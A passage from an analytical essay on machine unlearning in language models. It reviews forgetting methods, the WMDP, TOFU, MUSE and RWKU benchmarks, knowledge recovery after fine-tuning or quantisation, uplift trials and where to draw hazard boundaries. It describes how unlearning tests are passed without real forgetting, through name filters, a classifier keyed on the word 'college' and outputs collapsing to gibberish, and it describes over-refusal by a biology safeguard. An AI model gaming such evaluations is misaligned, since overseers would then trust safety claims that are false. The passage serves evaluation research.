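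*Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) develops a version of this method called selective gradient masking and compares it with two filters on a model trained on Wikipedia. The weak filter removes articles in the biology category. The strict filter also removes those on medicine and health, chemistry, and earth and environment, so it misses less biology but removes more material that isn't biology. At any given level of performance on general knowledge, or on subjects close to biology, gradient masking made the model worse at predicting biology than either filter did. The paper also reports that when some labels are wrong, gradient routing and Redirection for Erasing Memory, a method applied after training, remove more than filtering does.

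These results are encouraging, but "biology articles on Wikipedia" is a much clearer category than "dangerous biology". The comparison also measures how well a model predicts biology text, which isn't the same as how much it could help someone cause harm. And the developer has to reserve the weights before training, so the method can't repair an existing model or handle a target she thinks of later.

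Lee and colleagues reduce the need for labels in another way. They first use an ordinary forgetting method to suppress a capability, with labels for less than 0.01% of the training data. They then train a new model to imitate the suppressed model's outputs on unlabelled text, which is called distillation. The suppressed model doesn't display the unwanted capability, so the new one has little chance to learn it. A version that needs less computation starts from a damaged copy of the suppressed model instead of random weights. At its strongest setting, this version produced a model that resisted later attempts to teach the capability about as well as one trained on perfectly filtered data, and used 60–80% as much computation.

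A distilled model can be no better than the suppressed model it imitates. In an arithmetic test, Lee and colleagues wanted a model to keep addition and subtraction but lose multiplication and division. One forgetting method left it with 80% accuracy on the arithmetic it should keep and 1.3% on the rest. With RMU, the figures were 62% and 6.8%, and distilling from that model gave less protection against relearning. The distilled model can inherit unwanted knowledge that still shows in the suppressed model's outputs, as well as damage to abilities that should have been kept. The main experiments used easily separated targets, such as Korean in a model trained on equal amounts of Korean and English. Korean documents are easy to recognise, but judging whether a virology paper is dangerous may require an expert.

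Tolerance of missing labels helps most when the existing labels are correct and the gaps are random. Systematic gaps are harder to handle. If the labelled documents are all scientific papers, the reserved weights might learn to predict the style of a paper, and a lecture transcript on the same subject might still train the rest of the model. A tolerant method also cannot distinguish documents left unlabelled by mistake from those left unlabelled on purpose. If an engineer labels 40 of 60 quarry manuals as hazardous, she will want forgetting to extend to the other 20 if she overlooked them, but not if she left them out because quarry engineers need them.

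## Tests that stand in for having forgotten

After an engineer has labelled her documents and changed the model, she has to check whether it has forgotten what she wanted it to forget. She usually does this by asking it questions and counting the right answers. Like the labels, these questions are a proxy for what she wanted forgotten. They miss some of it and include some things she wanted the model to keep.

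### How a score becomes the target

Li and colleagues judge forgetting by lower accuracy on the WMDP questions and steady scores on general tests. That is a reasonable start, but researchers who use the questions to choose between models soon end up optimizing for the score. In *Forgetting That Sticks*, for instance, Sadhu, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) keep the version of their model with the lowest accuracy on the forget set, as long as its MMLU score has fallen by no more than 8 percentage points. Whether the model still knows a dangerous fact that no question covers doesn't affect that choice.

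Thaker, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Unlearning Benchmarks are Weak Measures of Progress*, surveyed 72 papers from a public list of work on unlearning in language models. In 82% of them, researchers judged success with one set of questions the model should fail and another it should still pass. Two benchmarks, TOFU and WMDP, appeared in 31% of the papers. Li and colleagues had warned that using WMDP alone "may yield a false sense of model safety", but Thaker and colleagues cite four papers that did so. Researchers still rely on these benchmarks. *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) calls TOFU "the de facto testbed", and *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* treats lower accuracy on WMDP as better forgetting.

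### The WMDP questions

WMDP has 1,520 questions on biology, 2,225 on cybersecurity and 412 on chemistry, each with four possible answers. Academics and technical consultants started from threat models, which describe the stages of an attack, and asked what an attacker would need to know at each stage. In cybersecurity, for example, the stages run from gathering information about a target to keeping control of a computer after breaking in. At least two experts from different organisations checked every question.

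For safety, the questions cover knowledge close to the hazard rather than the hazard itself, as the forget papers do. Li and colleagues describe three kinds: precursors, which someone would learn on the way to the dangerous knowledge; neighbours, which come from the same topic but fall just short of the sensitive part; and components, such as one part of a cyberweapon. Experts removed any question they considered sensitive, and two more specialists checked each biology and chemistry question for sensitive content.

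The test therefore works only if a model that loses the nearby knowledge also loses the hazardous knowledge. Li and colleagues checked this with 122 biology questions they had removed as too sensitive to publish. Two models scored about the same on these as on the public questions, both before and after forgetting. This is good evidence that the public questions are not just easy substitutes. But both sets came from the same writing process, so the comparison wouldn't reveal a weakness they share.

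### What a fall to chance shows

Li and colleagues tested CUT, a forerunner of RMU. CUT pushes a model's representation of hazardous text towards that of a novice. On Zephyr, a model with 7 billion parameters, accuracy fell from 65.5% to 29.3% in biology and from 42.9% to 24.9% in cybersecurity, while the MMLU score fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%.

If a model knows a share k of the answers and guesses evenly among the four options on the rest, then

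score = k + (1 − k)/4

By this formula, Zephyr could answer about 54% of the biology questions before unlearning, and 6% afterwards, without guessing. The 6% is probably not luck, since pure guessing would get between about 23% and 27% of the 1,520 questions right 95% of the time.

But the formula assumes that a model without the knowledge guesses evenly. The test takes whichever of A, B, C and D the model gives the highest probability, so it records an answer even if the model would have refused or written nonsense. A model that always ranks "C" highest would score about 25% regardless of how much knowledge it retains. A fall to chance-level accuracy could mean that the knowledge is gone, or that any word from the subject now disrupts the model's output.

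A score far below chance would suggest that the model has not forgotten. To choose a wrong answer 95% of the time, it has to be able to tell which answer is right.

Chance, which is 25%, may not be the right score to aim for, since the models that O'Brien and colleagues trained on filtered data still scored 34% to 37% on one version of the biology test. Those were different models answering a selection of the questions, so their scores don't set a standard for Zephyr. But if ordinary biology and test-taking skill explain such scores, a developer who pushes a model down to 25% may be removing that knowledge and skill too. CUT did remove some ordinary knowledge. Zephyr's score on MMLU's virology questions fell from 52.4% to 22.9%, although its college biology score barely changed.

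Li and colleagues say that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge needed for misuse, but that a model with a high score isn't necessarily dangerous, because it may not be able to combine what it knows into a working sequence of steps. They also acknowledge that multiple-choice questions don't test whether a model would give an attacker useful help when he needs it.

### TOFU, MUSE and RWKU

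Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) designed *TOFU* so that they would know exactly where a model had learned something. They had GPT-4 invent 200 authors and write 20 questions and answers about each. They then trained existing models on all 4,000 pairs and tested methods for removing 2, 10 or 20 of the authors. This training is short, so researchers can easily repeat it without those authors to produce the retrained reference.

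To compare the two models, Maini and colleagues calculate a truth ratio for each question q:

truth ratio = average of P(wrong answer | q)^(1/length) ÷ P(reworded right answer | q)^(1/length)

The average covers five wrong answers written in the same style as the right one. The exponent keeps long answers from scoring lower just because they are long. If the right answer scores 0.5 and the wrong ones average 0.1, the ratio is 0.2, and the model clearly rates the right answer as more probable. A ratio of 5 would mean that it rates the wrong answers as much more probable, which would not be expected of a model that was never trained on information about the author.

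Forget quality is the result of a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares the changed model with the retrained one by the share of questions whose truth ratio is below each possible value. A value near 1 means that the test found no clear difference, which is easier to achieve with few questions. With 2 authors and 40 questions, the two models' shares can differ by up to about 30 percentage points before the test rejects a match at the usual 5% level. With 20 authors and 400 questions, the limit is about 10 points.

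*MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024) uses real text, either BBC news articles or the Harry Potter novels. It tests whether a model can continue a passage word for word or answer questions about the text, and whether an outsider can tell that it was trained on that text. It also examines what the model keeps and how well a method copes with large or repeated requests.

The privacy test compares the forget text with similar text the model has never seen. Let a be the chance that a random forget passage looks less familiar to the model than a random unseen one. The leakage score is

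(a for the changed model − a for the retrained model) ÷ a for the retrained model

For a retrained model, a is usually about 0.5. If the changed model has a = 0.2, the score is −0.6, because the forget text still looks familiar. If a = 0.8, the score is +0.6, because the text looks too unfamiliar. Both count as failures. Only one of the eight methods that Lee and colleagues tested avoided severe leakage.

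In RWKU, short for Real World Knowledge Unlearning, Jin and colleagues (2024) ask a model to forget 200 famous people, supplying only their names and no forget set. The 13,131 questions include fill-in-the-blank sentences and attempts to trick the model into answering. The model must also keep "neighbouring" knowledge. Thaker and colleagues object that the benchmark assumes target and neighbouring knowledge don't overlap. If a singer is a target and her husband is a neighbour, their marriage belongs to both. None of the methods that came with the benchmark did well on both sets of questions.

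Yoon and colleagues compared how the four benchmarks define success:

| Benchmark | What counts as forgotten | Comparison with a retrained reference |
|---|---|---|
| WMDP | Fewer right answers about hazardous subjects | No |
| TOFU | Truth ratios like those of a model that never read about the authors | Yes, though some later papers leave it out |
| MUSE | Little overlap with the original text and answers, and no sign of past training | For the privacy test only |
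| RWKU | Fewer right answers to many kinds of question about a person | No |

### Why a lower score can be worse

Suppose a publisher has the Harry Potter novels removed from a model's training data, but a fan-written encyclopaedia stays in, as in MUSE. A tester writes 100 questions about the novels. The answers to 30 of them are in the encyclopaedia, and the other 70 are about details found only in the novels. The figures in this example are invented.

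| Model | Right answers, encyclopaedia questions (30) | Right answers, novel-only questions (70) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 28 | 52 | 80 |
| Retrained without the novels | 28 | 2 | 30 |
| After method A | 27 | 4 | 31 |
| After method B | 2 | 28 | 30 |
| Refuses every question | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If a lower score is better, the model that refuses everything gets the best result, even though it is much further from the retrained reference than method A's model, and fans of the books would notice. Comparing total scores with the reference's is better but still not enough, because method B matches the total exactly while keeping details from the novels and losing what the model had learned from the encyclopaedia. The tester has to compare the models question by question.

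If the company wanted the model never to discuss Harry Potter, the model that refuses would be the right one, and the retrained reference wouldn't matter. The score alone doesn't show whether that is what the company wanted.

*Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* (2024) reports that, on the two larger TOFU tasks, models treated with earlier methods scored far lower than the retrained model for word overlap with the forgotten answers, mainly because the methods had made them write nonsense.

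Thaker and colleagues combined two questions in one prompt, as Hu and colleagues later did. One question was about a TOFU author the model should forget, and the other was about an author it should keep. The retrained model gave a vague, made-up description of the first author and named the second correctly. A model trained to prefer refusals replied only that it couldn't help. A third system named both authors. It used ECO, the method from Liu, Wang and colleagues that detects prompts about the target and distorts them. The refusal-trained model and the ECO system had both given usable answers when asked about the second author alone.

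### Passing without forgetting

Thaker and colleagues also showed that a system can pass with a simple filter and no change to the trained model. Every TOFU question or its answer is supposed to contain the author's full name, so their filter replaces any exchange containing a forbidden name with an apology. On the task with 20 authors, it blocked 99.7% of the forget questions and none of the others. It missed one exchange that gave only a surname. An apology would not earn credit under TOFU's own measure, since a retrained model wouldn't give one, but a paper that counted only missing answers would report almost perfect forgetting.

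The first version of ECO passed WMDP partly by accident. Its classifier was trained on the benchmark's own questions rather than on the synthetic examples described earlier. The standard testing software puts a line naming the subject before every question, and many of the harmless subjects have names such as "college biology". The classifier had learned to use the word "college" to identify harmless questions. Without that line, it sorted only 37% of the questions correctly, fewer than the 50% expected from random guessing.

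Thaker and colleagues then trained a classifier on half of the questions and used it as a filter. On the other half, the filter lowered accuracy in biology to 31.7%, close to the 31.2% that Li and colleagues had reported for RMU on the full set. A test score of 31% therefore doesn't show whether a model has changed or is unchanged behind a filter. When they trained the classifier on the WMDP forget and retain papers instead, it did no better than chance on the questions, probably because scientific articles look so unlike multiple-choice questions.

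Small changes to the harmless questions could also make a good result disappear. Thaker and colleagues put "SARS-CoV-2" among the wrong answers to MMLU questions, before Hu and colleagues ran a similar test with "Mpro". The original model's accuracy generally rose slightly, but the accuracy of the model changed with RMU fell by 28%.

### Whether the knowledge comes back

A stricter test is to try to recover the knowledge. Li and colleagues trained a probe, a small classifier that takes a model's internal representations as input, on half of the WMDP questions. They tested it on the rest, so any right answers had to draw on knowledge in the model. It did only slightly better than guessing. An automated attack on two prompts, one from biology and one from cybersecurity, also failed. But further training on cybersecurity text restored the model's score in that subject.

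Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Dual-constrained Erasure for Robust LLM Safety Alignment*, measured WMDP accuracy immediately after forgetting and again after further training on a fifth of the forget set:

| Model and method | Biology | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 (8 billion parameters), gradient ascent | 37.6% to 52.4% | 35.4% to 59.6% |
| Llama 3, ELM | 32.2% to 41.2% | 27.2% to 38.5% |
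| Qwen2.5 (3 billion parameters), gradient ascent | 36.7% to 42.3% | 37.4% to 45.1% |
| Qwen2.5, CIR | 31.4% to 32.3% | 31.3% to 31.5% |
| Qwen2.5, the paper's own method | 30.9% to 31.5% | 29.8% to 31.0% |

CIR and ELM are earlier methods, and CIR did nearly as well as the new one. On Llama, gradient ascent was only about 5 points worse than ELM in biology right after forgetting, but about 11 points worse after further training. Testing only right after forgetting would have missed much of the difference.

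The model may have learned some of this knowledge from the training text rather than recovered it. The 59.6% score is higher than the 51.8% that GPT-4 scored on the cybersecurity questions in the original WMDP tests. Unless the two set-ups differ in some important way, the small Llama model probably learned some of this knowledge during the attack.

Researchers could separate the two by giving the same further training to a model that never had the knowledge. Suppose both models start at 30%, and the training raises that model to 36% and the one that was made to forget to 50%. About 14 of the second model's 20 points would then come from something it had kept. Without such a reference model, researchers could train on some facts and test on others that don't follow from them, much as Li and colleagues divided the questions for their probe.

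Knowledge can also return without an attacker. Companies often compress a finished model by rounding its weights to a small set of values, a process called quantisation. Sadhu and colleagues found that typical forgetting methods spread tiny changes over billions of weights. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, they estimate changes of around 0.000001 per weight, while the smallest gap between the allowed values is about 0.0008, so rounding undoes most of the changes. In their tests, models changed by gradient-based methods regained up to about 5 to 7 percentage points of accuracy. A developer should at least test the compressed version that people will use.

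Sadhu and colleagues also try to tell removal from suppression by looking at the connections inside the model. Their measure first estimates how much each connection s contributed to the forgotten answers, then adds up the changes:

divergence = Σ |s before − s after| ÷ Σ |s before|

A value near 0 suggests that the original route to the answer is intact, and a value near 1 suggests that the method has dismantled it. But a method that damages the whole model will also score highly, as the measure's developers acknowledge, so the rest of the model must be checked separately. The measure also depends on finding the right connections, and the evidence for it comes from a company laboratory testing its own method.

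### From questions to the laboratory

Even a perfect measure of what a model knows wouldn't tell a company how much harm it prevents by removing that knowledge. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, studied the step from knowledge to practice in a randomised trial with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. Half could use the internet, and the other half could also use the leading language models of mid-2025, with their safety classifiers switched off. For eight weeks, the participants worked alone on tasks that together represent building a virus from a known genetic sequence. (They made a standard laboratory virus that carries a fluorescent protein.)

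The main measure was how many people completed three core tasks in sequence: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Of the 77 people with language models, 4 did so (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without (6.6%). Growing cells succeeded for 68.8% of participants with language models and 55.3% of those without, though the difference could be due to chance. Participants with language models also tended to get further through the steps of each task. The models often made mistakes when they had to supply exact DNA sequences or choose materials. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model.

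WMDP has a category of questions about this kind of work, and similar models had beaten experts on other biology tests. Making such a model forget the subject could have removed only the help it was giving, which in this trial was too small to detect in the number of people who finished.

The effect could still have been substantial. With so few successes, the results are compatible with anything from language models cutting the completion rate by three quarters to more than doubling it. Hong and colleagues had expected 18.8% of the internet group to finish, and estimate that their trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Combining all the tasks, they estimate that language models most likely multiplied the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. They also warn against treating the results as a worst case, because newer tools make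 fewer errors and people are getting better at using them. The trial did not measure how much a model would help an expert.

The advantage is much clearer in tasks done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that access to language models roughly quadrupled novices' odds of a correct answer, raising their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. Practical skills that are hard to learn from text, such as keeping cells free of contamination, may explain the difference between the two studies.

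Neither study tested a model that had been made to forget anything. Testing one would require a third group with access to the changed model. If the original model raised completion to 10% and forgetting brought it back to 5%, researchers would need about 430 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Researchers understandably use multiple-choice questions instead, but a threshold such as Anthropic's CB-1 concerns what happens in the laboratory.

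### Matching the test to the target

A developer can choose a test only after deciding which kind of thing the model should lose:

| Target | What to compare the model with | What to test |
|---|---|---|
| Listed examples | Models retrained without them | Answers question by question, and whether an outsider can detect the deletion |
| A fact | A stated list of what should go and what should stay | Rewordings, other facts that imply it, and unrelated facts about the same subject |
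| A concept | A model trained without it, at a smaller scale if necessary | New examples from different sources, including borderline cases on both sides |
| A capability | A model that never had it, after the same prompts and further training | The best performance anyone can draw out within a stated budget, and if possible how much it helps real users |
| A behaviour | A written policy with an acceptable rate | A large sample of ordinary requests, including harmless ones that resemble the target |

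Tests of behaviours need larger samples than most people would expect. If a model gives no dangerous answers to n requests, the developer can be about 95% confident that the true rate of such answers is below 3/n. To show that the rate is below one in a thousand, she needs about 3,000 requests without a failure, and they must resemble those users will make.

For concepts and capabilities, she should have someone else write some of the questions and keep them hidden until she has chosen a model. Otherwise she will tend to pick whichever version happens to do best on the questions she can see. If she then uses the hidden questions to choose again, she needs a new set.

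## How far a vague target limits steering by forgetting

Whoever writes the hidden questions still has to decide what they should cover, and an instruction to forget "undesirable" material gives that person no exact definition to work from. The following argument suggests that no forgetting method can make up for this:

1. A forgetting method can separate the target from everything else only as finely as its instructions do.
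2. If the target is "undesirable" information or behaviour, the instructions are proxies, such as a forget set, a retain set and a test.
3. The proxies miss part of the target and overreach into harmless material.
4. A better method would only follow the same proxies more closely, so it can't repair a wrong target.

### How much the argument proves

The first premise is false if taken literally. In experiments by Goel and colleagues, one method removed the effect of poisoned images after receiving only a tenth of them. It worked because its assumptions about how a model stores such effects happened to fit the poison, though they did not fit swapped labels.

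The argument needs only the weaker premise that several companies can supply the same model and data but want different results. No method can then satisfy them all. Suppose 100 companies each use the same three forum posts about home-made bombs as a forget set. Sixty want to remove instructions for making bombs at home, 30 want to remove all explosives, and 10 want to remove all home-made weapons. A method that always removes home-made bombs satisfies 60 companies, and no method can do better without more information. Choosing among the three readings at random would satisfy about 33. A better algorithm can therefore guess better what people usually want, but only up to this limit.

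Existing methods often fall well short of that limit. *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) finds that they tend either to leave the knowledge recoverable by emphasising keywords in the prompt, or to make the model lose much else as well. An exact target would not fix either problem. Suppose a filter finds 90% of the hazardous documents, and a method removes the effect of 70% of the documents it receives and nothing else. Together they remove the effect of 63% of the hazardous documents. A perfect method would raise this to 90%, while a perfect filter would raise it only to 70%, so the company should work on the method first. If the method already removed the effect of 95% of what it received, improving the filter would help more.

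The argument also doesn't apply when the request lists the exact data to remove. When Susan asks a company to remove her phone number, the engineer has the digits and doesn't need a proxy for them. The difficulty grows as the request becomes more general. Cooper and colleagues see no single obvious way to turn a goal like removing "how to synthesize a toxic molecule" into a task for an algorithm.

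### The comparison with rewards

Developers have a similar problem in reinforcement learning, where a system tries different actions and becomes more likely to repeat those that earn the most reward. They have to express what they want as a rule for giving rewards. Suppose a cleaning robot earns a point for every piece of rubbish it puts in a bin. It could earn more by tipping the bin over and refilling it than by keeping the room clean. Barez and colleagues compare forgetting targets to such rewards because developers often have to revise both as they discover new failures.

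Forgetting methods can also improve a metric through shortcuts, such as making a model write nonsense or always answer "C". As with the robot, training improves the metric the developer chose without producing the result she wanted.

The comparison is weaker when it comes to what happens as training improves. Let T be the target and P what the proxy covers. If a method removed exactly P and changed nothing else, the cost of a bad proxy would be

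cost = c_m · |T∖P| + c_o · |P∖T|

where the bars count documents, c_m is the average cost of missing a hazardous one and c_o is the average cost of wrongly removing a harmless one. No improvement in the method could push the cost above this figure. A bad reward has no such ceiling, because a more capable system may find ways of earning it that the developer never imagined. A clumsy robot might just clean the room, and only a more skilful one would learn to tip over the bin.

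A forgetting method starts with a model that already has the unwanted knowledge, so failing to remove it leaves the company no worse off, unless the company relaxes other safeguards because it believes the model is safe. A bad reward, by contrast, can teach a system harmful behaviour it never had. But the developer may see the robot tip over the bin, whereas a recipe left in a model's weights stays hidden until someone finds a prompt that elicits it.

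A reward scores everything the system does, including things the developer never considered, while a forget set marks certain outputs as bad without ranking the alternatives.

### What the model should answer instead

This leads to a separate objection, that training a model not to give answer A to question Q doesn't specify what it should answer instead. Suppose the answer is one word from a vocabulary of 128,000. The ordinary training loss for teaching the model to answer A, −log p(A | Q), reaches its minimum only when A has a probability of 1. But if the aim is to reduce p(A | Q) to 0, the model can divide its probability among the other 127,999 words in any way. The aim doesn't favour an honest answer over a false one or gibberish.

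When the data to be forgotten is listed, a model retrained without it shows how the model should behave after forgetting. *TULIP* (2026) aims for a model that behaves as if it had never seen the forget data, and counts refusals as a departure from that goal. The paper reports that its method often produces plausible but incorrect answers, as the retrained model does.

People may not want those answers, though. *A Closer Look at Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* examined a model trained on all of TOFU's fictitious authors except the ones to be forgotten. GPT-4o judged 74% of its answers about the missing authors to be hallucinations. In the dataset, the author Hsiao Yun-Hwa's father is a civil engineer and her mother is unemployed, but the model described her parents as a renowned makeup artist and a dedicated research scientist. The paper warns that if this happened to a real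 person, others might believe the false account, and the person might have to reveal the truth to correct it.

The paper's alternative is to make every next word as unpredictable as possible. This gives the method a definite goal, which is equal probability for each of the 128,000 words, but a model that fully reached it would answer in random words. *MEOW* (2024) argues for "soft" unlearning, in which the model gives a wrong but understandable answer, because refusals and nonsense would greatly harm the user's experience. A wrong answer may be acceptable for the plot of a novel, but if Susan wants her address removed, it could send strangers to someone else's door.

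A developer can also choose the replacement answer. The method in *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) trains the model to answer "No idea" to the forget questions, and it also achieved complete forgetting with "Don't know that". To see whether the refusals spread, the researchers asked 400 questions on neighbouring subjects, each in ten wordings. The model never answered with the exact phrase, but 3.4% of its answers were refusals of some kind and another 0.8% repeated words from a refusal. The combined rate was 0.5% for questions about space missions and 9.0% for questions related to the Cod Wars, a series of fishing disputes between Britain and Iceland.

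The objection therefore applies to methods like gradient ascent, which only make an answer less likely, and a developer can address it by specifying a replacement answer. The developer must still decide which questions should get the replacement, such as whether the model should reply "No idea" to someone asking about Icelandic fishing limits.

### Vague instructions that name an answer

Other ways of steering a model also depend on vague words. In refusal training, a developer pairs harmful requests with refusals, and "harmful request" is no clearer than "dangerous knowledge". But when she adds a request to the training set, she also specifies how the model should respond to it.

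With refusals, she has to sort every request into one of two groups. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes a method that judges the answer instead of the request. The model first learns to reason about a written policy. Reinforcement learning then penalises unsafe answers in proportion to their severity and rewards helpful ones, including those that help indirectly by suggesting a safer alternative.

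This makes borderline cases easier to handle. Suppose a user asks why some fertilisers explode, and suppose, to simplify, that the reward is helpfulness minus a penalty for danger. The figures are invented:

| Answer | Helpfulness | Penalty | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A detailed procedure for making a bomb | 0.9 | 1.0 | −0.1 |
| A refusal | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| An account of past accidents and how to store fertiliser safely | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.6 |

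If one rater gave the account of accidents a penalty of 0.3 instead of 0.1, its reward would fall to 0.4 and it would still be the best answer, so the raters don't need to agree on where danger begins. But an engineer building a forget set would have to put the account in that set, in the retain set or in neither, and the same disagreement could change her decision.

The paper reports that OpenAI's GPT-5, trained in this way, was safer on dual-use prompts than the earlier model o3, had less severe failures and gave much more helpful answers. The two models differ in other ways, but the paper's controlled experiments also favoured the new training. *ALTSTEER* (2026) makes a smaller change. It keeps the line between answering and refusing, but steers the model to explain its refusals and offer constructive alternatives.

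After Claude's initial training, Anthropic trains it to behave in line with the values in a document called Claude's constitution. Written constitutions like this are vague in a similar way, because two people could apply the same principle differently. But a principle can include reasons and exceptions, which help with requests nobody thought to list, whereas a forget set contains only examples.

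All three approaches guide the model's answers but leave its knowledge in place. A company that needs the knowledge removed from the weights can't use them as a substitute for forgetting, however well they handle borderline requests.

### Choosing a border

A company that does want to remove hazardous documents has to decide how many mistakes of each kind it will accept. Take the earlier example of a million training documents, 2,000 of them hazardous. The company could use the strict filter or a looser one:

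| Filter | Hazardous documents missed | Harmless documents removed | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 200 | 3,200 | 90% | 36% |
| Looser | 600 | 400 | 70% | 78% |

By the cost formula above, the strict filter is better if

200c_m + 3,200c_o < 600c_m + 400c_o

which simplifies to c_m > 7c_o. The strict filter is worth using only if missing one hazardous document is more than seven times as bad as wrongly removing a harmless one.

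No measurement of the filters gives that ratio. A biosecurity official might put it at 1,000, and a publisher of medical textbooks at 3. Research could bring their estimates closer, for example by showing how much a typical missed document would help an attacker. But they would still have to weigh a small chance of many deaths against a certain, minor loss to thousands of students and doctors, who aren't necessarily the people the filter protects. That is a value judgement, and the company makes it whenever it picks a filter, even if nobody writes the ratio down.

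A better filter can sometimes make the judgement unnecessary. A third filter that missed 200 hazardous documents and removed only 400 harmless ones would be at least as good as the other two on both counts, so the official and the publisher could both accept it without settling their ratio. A better filter would not help with a document that is both useful to doctors and dangerous, because someone would still have to decide how to label it.

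Anthropic made a choice of this kind publicly when it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. It used filters rather than changing the model's weights, but the trade-off is the same. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* describes the safeguards as conservative and says they were triggered in under 5% of sessions on average. They blocked almost all biology requests and passed them to a less capable model. The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’* quotes a complaint that Fable 5 "still refuses to answer how babies are made" and reports that the blocking became a running joke.

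According to *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), Anthropic expected its safeguards to frustrate legitimate users but accepted this because misuse in biology could be catastrophic. The alternative was to delay the whole model by weeks or months. The paper also notes that the border between harmful and legitimate biology is hard to draw. For example, making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it protects against, and scientists developed the blood-pressure drug captopril by isolating toxic components of snake venom.

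Over several weeks, the company rewrote the rules its filter learns from to describe harmless uses in detail, asked various experts to comment on the changes, and retrained the filter. In August it announced the new version, which it says distinguishes harmless questions from dual-use ones more accurately, so part of the improvement is technical. But as a deliberate safety margin, the filter still blocks requests that are very likely harmless. The remaining restrictions mainly affect professional scientists. In *Expanding support for scientists*, Anthropic offers laboratories credits and discounts but still limits biology and chemistry researchers to its less capable Opus models.

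### Correcting the target in rounds

Barez and colleagues propose refining the target in rounds, as developers refine rewards. The engineer removes what she can identify, testers look for what is left, and she adds what they find to the forget set.

Rounds of testing don't require a definition of "dangerous", but they do require testers who can recognise a dangerous answer. Testers can often do this. Two chemists, for example, might disagree on a rule but still agree about 95 of 100 actual answers. Testing therefore helps most with ambiguous instructions and overlooked cases, and least where the testers' values differ.

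Testers also have to come across the failures. Suppose the first forget set misses 200 documents, and testers could notice the effects of only 120 of them. If testers catch half of the remaining noticeable documents in each round, 15 of those are left after three rounds along with the other 80, and more rounds can't bring the total below 80.

Each round can also damage the model, and Barez and colleagues point out that the next round then starts from the damaged model. If each round removed 2% of the model's remaining usefulness, ten rounds would remove about 18%. The engineer can avoid compounding the damage by going back to the original weights each time and applying the whole enlarged forget set at once, but she then has to repeat all the work. Neither approach changes the copies of earlier versions that people have already downloaded.

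### Letting the model draw the line

A company might instead give the model a few examples to forget and rely on the forgetting to spread to similar material. This could work because a language model has seen the word "weapon" used in far more text than any engineer could label, so it may capture the category better than the engineer's forget set does. Making models forget some kinds of harmful request has also reduced their harmful answers to other kinds, which is called the ripple effect.

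The engineer has to decide how far the forgetting should spread and test it on cases she didn't train on. Otherwise she can't tell whether the wider forgetting is helpful or harmful. If she wanted the model to forget how to make bombs and it also became unable to help with quarrying, she would need to know whether the company minds. Where people disagree about what counts as dangerous, the model's concept of danger may be a mixture of their views that none of them would accept.

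In *Hallucination-Guided Unlearning*, Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) leave even the choice of examples partly to the model. They note that harmful content is "difficult to enumerate" and use the model's errors to find candidates for removal. Their method looks for claims that the evidence doesn't support, traces them to a small number of the model's internal units, and adjusts those units while limiting changes to the model's other predictions.

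Targeting hallucinations may be a good way to reduce false statements, but it is a poor way to identify dangerous content. It gives no basis for removing a correct recipe for a poison, which isn't a hallucination, but it does cover an invented birthday for a minor poet, which harms hardly anyone. The paper's main example of strong forgetting is a low score in economics, not in a hazardous subject.

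### Removing a whole subject

If dangerous biology is hard to separate from the rest, a company could remove all biology from its model. A bank's customer-service assistant, for example, doesn't need to explain how viruses replicate. "Biology" has borderline cases too, such as the chemistry of cooking, but misclassifying those matters much less than misclassifying facts about pathogens. Removing all biology also removes many of the harmless facts from which a model could work out a dangerous one.

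To do this, the company has to define the subject and show that its users can do without it. A useful first measure is the share of requests that concern the subject. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) estimates from usage data for Anthropic's models that about 0.85% of requests relate to pathogens. For a service that handles a million requests a day, that is 8,500, some of them from doctors in the middle of an outbreak. The figure also leaves out requests about hygiene or food safety that the model would answer worse if it forgot the subject.

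For a general assistant, the loss is harder to justify. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) warns that removing dual-use abilities entirely could make models useless to legitimate researchers. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), which considers how to give cyber defenders better access to AI than attackers have, discusses controls in general and says that changes to a model's overall functions are easier to make but crude. Controls aimed at cyber abilities should do less damage to its other abilities, though some need further research.

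### Listing what a model may know

The company could instead list what the model may know and remove everything else. Security engineers call such a list an allow-list. Its great advantage is that nobody has to foresee each danger. A model restricted to banking would lose instructions even for weapons that no one at the bank had heard of.

To write an allow-list, the bank has to define the assistant's job and everything the job requires. That may be feasible for a narrow product. For an assistant that should help anyone with any legitimate task, "legitimate" is as vague as "undesirable", and the list would have to cover most of human knowledge. The model also loses whatever the engineer leaves off an allow-list, whereas it keeps whatever the engineer leaves out of a forget set. If nobody thought to include funerals, for example, the bank's assistant might be unable to tell a customer how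 a funeral affects a joint account.

The list also has to include some risky material. An assistant that helps customers avoid fraud needs information about how fraud works. A model also needs a wide range of text to learn fluent English and sound reasoning, and this text covers subjects that aren't on the list. The bank could start with an ordinary model and train it further on banking alone, but large models tend to keep abilities that later training doesn't use. A more promising approach is to train a new model to imitate the old one only on permitted tasks. Even then, the permitted skills might combine into one that the bank would have left off its list.

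### Deciding by who is asking

For some requests, a company can't determine the right response without knowing who is asking. Wybitul's example is a question about which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognise. An immunologist might ask it while designing a vaccine. Someone trying to modify a virus to escape the immune system might also ask it, as one of a series of ordinary-looking questions that add up to a request the model would refuse.

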